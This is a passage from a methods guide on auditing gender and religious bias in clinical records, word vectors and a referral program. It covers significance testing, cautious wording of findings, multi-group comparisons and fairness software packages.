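The diagnosis explains part of the gap, but among patients without the diagnosis, the word is still about twice as common in women's records. The sample sentences suggest that doctors attribute women's chest pain to anxiety more often than men's. If past doctors also referred those women less often, the program may have learned to treat the word as a reason not to refer.

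### Test the program

In a separate test set, a panel of cardiologists identifies 500 women and 500 men who need a referral. The program picks out 350 of the women (70%) and 390 of the men (78%), a gap of 8 points with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. The auditor removes "anxious" and five related words from the training and test records, then retrains the program. It now picks out 370 of the women (74%) and the same number of men as before, so the gap shrinks to 4 points.

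Because the same patients appear in both tests, the auditor should look at how each patient's result changed. If the new program gains 30 women and loses 10, and gains 10 men and loses 10, the gap narrows by 4 points, with an interval from about 1 to 7. Retraining several times from different random starts would show whether the improvement depends on one lucky run. The auditor should also check whether unnecessary referrals rose.

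### Report no more than the audit tested

A finding should give the text, the groups, the size of the difference, its uncertainty and the system tested. For "anxious", it could read:

In the held-out records of 4,000 women and 4,000 men with chest pain, "anxious" appeared in 12% of women's records and 6% of men's (odds ratio 2.1, 95% interval 1.8 to 2.5). The difference remained significant after correction for 1,000 tests. The word passed the vector test before and after debiasing. After the auditors removed "anxious" and five related words and retrained the referral program, the gap in recall between women and men narrowed from 8 to 4 percentage points (95% interval for the change, 1 to 7). The audit covers one program at one hospital and does not explain the remaining gap.

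Common results invite stronger claims than they support:

| Result | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A word passes the vector test | "With these five pairs, the word leaned no further than 95% of control words." | "The word is neutral." |
| A word differs in use | "The word was twice as common in women's records." | "Doctors are biased against women." |
| The test finds no difference | "The data are compatible with odds ratios from 0.7 to 1.6." | "Doctors use the word equally for women and men." |
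| A linear probe does no better than chance on new words | "This linear probe did not recover gender." | "The vectors contain no gender information." |
| The program's gap shrinks after a deletion | "Removing these six words narrowed the gap in this program." | "The program is now fair." |

The report should also include the full word list, the negative results and any departure from the dated file.

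### More than two groups

Comparing every pair among four groups takes six tests per word, or 6,000 tests for 1,000 words. The auditor can first test each word for any difference among the four groups, then compare pairs only for words that show one. The size of the smallest group limits which differences the audit can detect. If a word appears in 1% of one group's 4,000 records and 2% of another's 400, the difference would reach significance only about 29% of the time, even before correcting for multiple tests. Merging small groups makes differences easier to detect but can hide opposite patterns within the merged group.

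To cover more than two groups, vector methods replace word pairs with sets that have one word per group. *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'* (Schlender and Spanakis, 2020) used sets such as church, mosque and synagogue to compare three debiasing methods. The most effective, conceptor debiasing, weakens the directions associated with religion without removing them completely. It reduced measured religious bias by an average of 82% in word2vec vectors, 97% in GloVe vectors and 55% in ConceptNet vectors.

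Mean Average Cosine (MAC) averages the distances between religious words and a list of stereotypes. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that it compares each religion with stereotypes about the others as well as its own. If debiasing moves every religion away from every stereotype, the score improves even when one religion remains closest to "terrorist". Hard debiasing raised MAC from 0.859 to 0.934, where 1 means no similarity on average, but they found no change in the pattern for "muslim" when they analyzed debiased vectors. An auditor should therefore report results for each group separately.

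### Other languages, private records and closed models

When auditing records in another language, the auditor should build the word lists with native speakers instead of translating them. Spanish has "enfermera" for a female nurse and "enfermero" for a male one, so the form of the word gives the nurse's gender. Counting the forms together shows whether the records mention nurses more often for one group of patients, while counting them separately mostly shows the gender of the nurses. Combining forms also gives the auditor more occurrences to compare, since a verb with many endings may be common overall but rare in each form. Nouns for objects make useful controls when testing the vectors, because their gender is only grammatical.

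If the records are private, the hospital can run the analysis on its own computers and release only totals. Privacy rules often require hiding counts below ten, which would remove the words that rarely appear in one group's records. Reporting these counts as "fewer than ten" preserves some of the information. If a drug appears in 60 of 1,000 men's records and fewer than ten of 1,000 women's, it is more than six times as common in the men's. Hospital staff with permission to read the records should review the sample sentences and remove patients' names from any word list before publication.

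For a closed model, an outside auditor can usually count words in the text the system receives and test its decisions, but can't inspect its internal vectors. Some providers sell access to an embedding model, which the auditor can use to score words and sentences. Because the auditor can't retrain the model, the interval covers only the choice of pairs and sentences. Running the same 100 records at the beginning and end of the audit would help detect any changes the provider makes to the model in between. The report should give the model's name, version and test dates, and make no claim about how its vectors or training text produced the result.

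### Software

*WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package for fixed word vectors and compares it with three others: Fair Embedding Engine, Responsibly and EmbeddingBiasScores. WEFE has the most debiasing methods of the four and a common format for word lists. It supports only measures that use such lists, so an auditor has to write other tests, such as probes. *Fair Embedding Engine* (2020) measures the share of a word's neighbours that lean male, which is useful after hard debiasing because words often keep their neighbours. *WordBias* (2021) displays associations for combinations of groups. Five experts found it easy to use, though some felt overwhelmed at first.

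Two newer packages cover language models. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) provides measures based on vectors, word probabilities and generated text for models in the widely used Hugging Face format. The user has to specify which of a model's vectors represents a word, and should report that choice. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) also supports some hosted models and includes checks on the evaluation data. It checks whether a measure suits the chosen model before running it, and saves the settings with each result.

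| Package | Measures | Corrections | Best use in this audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEFE | 6 | 5 | Scoring fixed vectors before and after debiasing |
| Fair Embedding Engine | 5 | 3 | Checking neighbours |
| Responsibly | 3 | 1 | A second implementation of a score |
| EmbeddingBiasScores | 6 | None | A second implementation of a score |
| WordBias | Visual display | None | Exploring combinations of groups |
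| FairLangProc | Vectors, probabilities and generated text | Several | Open language models |
| FairLMs | 33 | 14 | Comparing a system before and after a correction, including some hosted models |
| keyperm | Word counts by document | None | Testing differences in use |

The counts in the first four rows come from Badilla and colleagues. Their comparison table gives seven measures for WEFE, but they name six, so the WEFE row here uses six. Keyperm, Mildenberger's package for the statistical language R, handles the text half of the audit, so an auditor will probably need at least two packages.

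Software errors can also affect a finding. According to the change log on *WEFE*'s page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, an early version swapped the labels in one measure and could give wrong results. Another version left out the last pair of target words in a different measure. An auditor should report version numbers and test a package on a small example worked out by hand before using it on real records.
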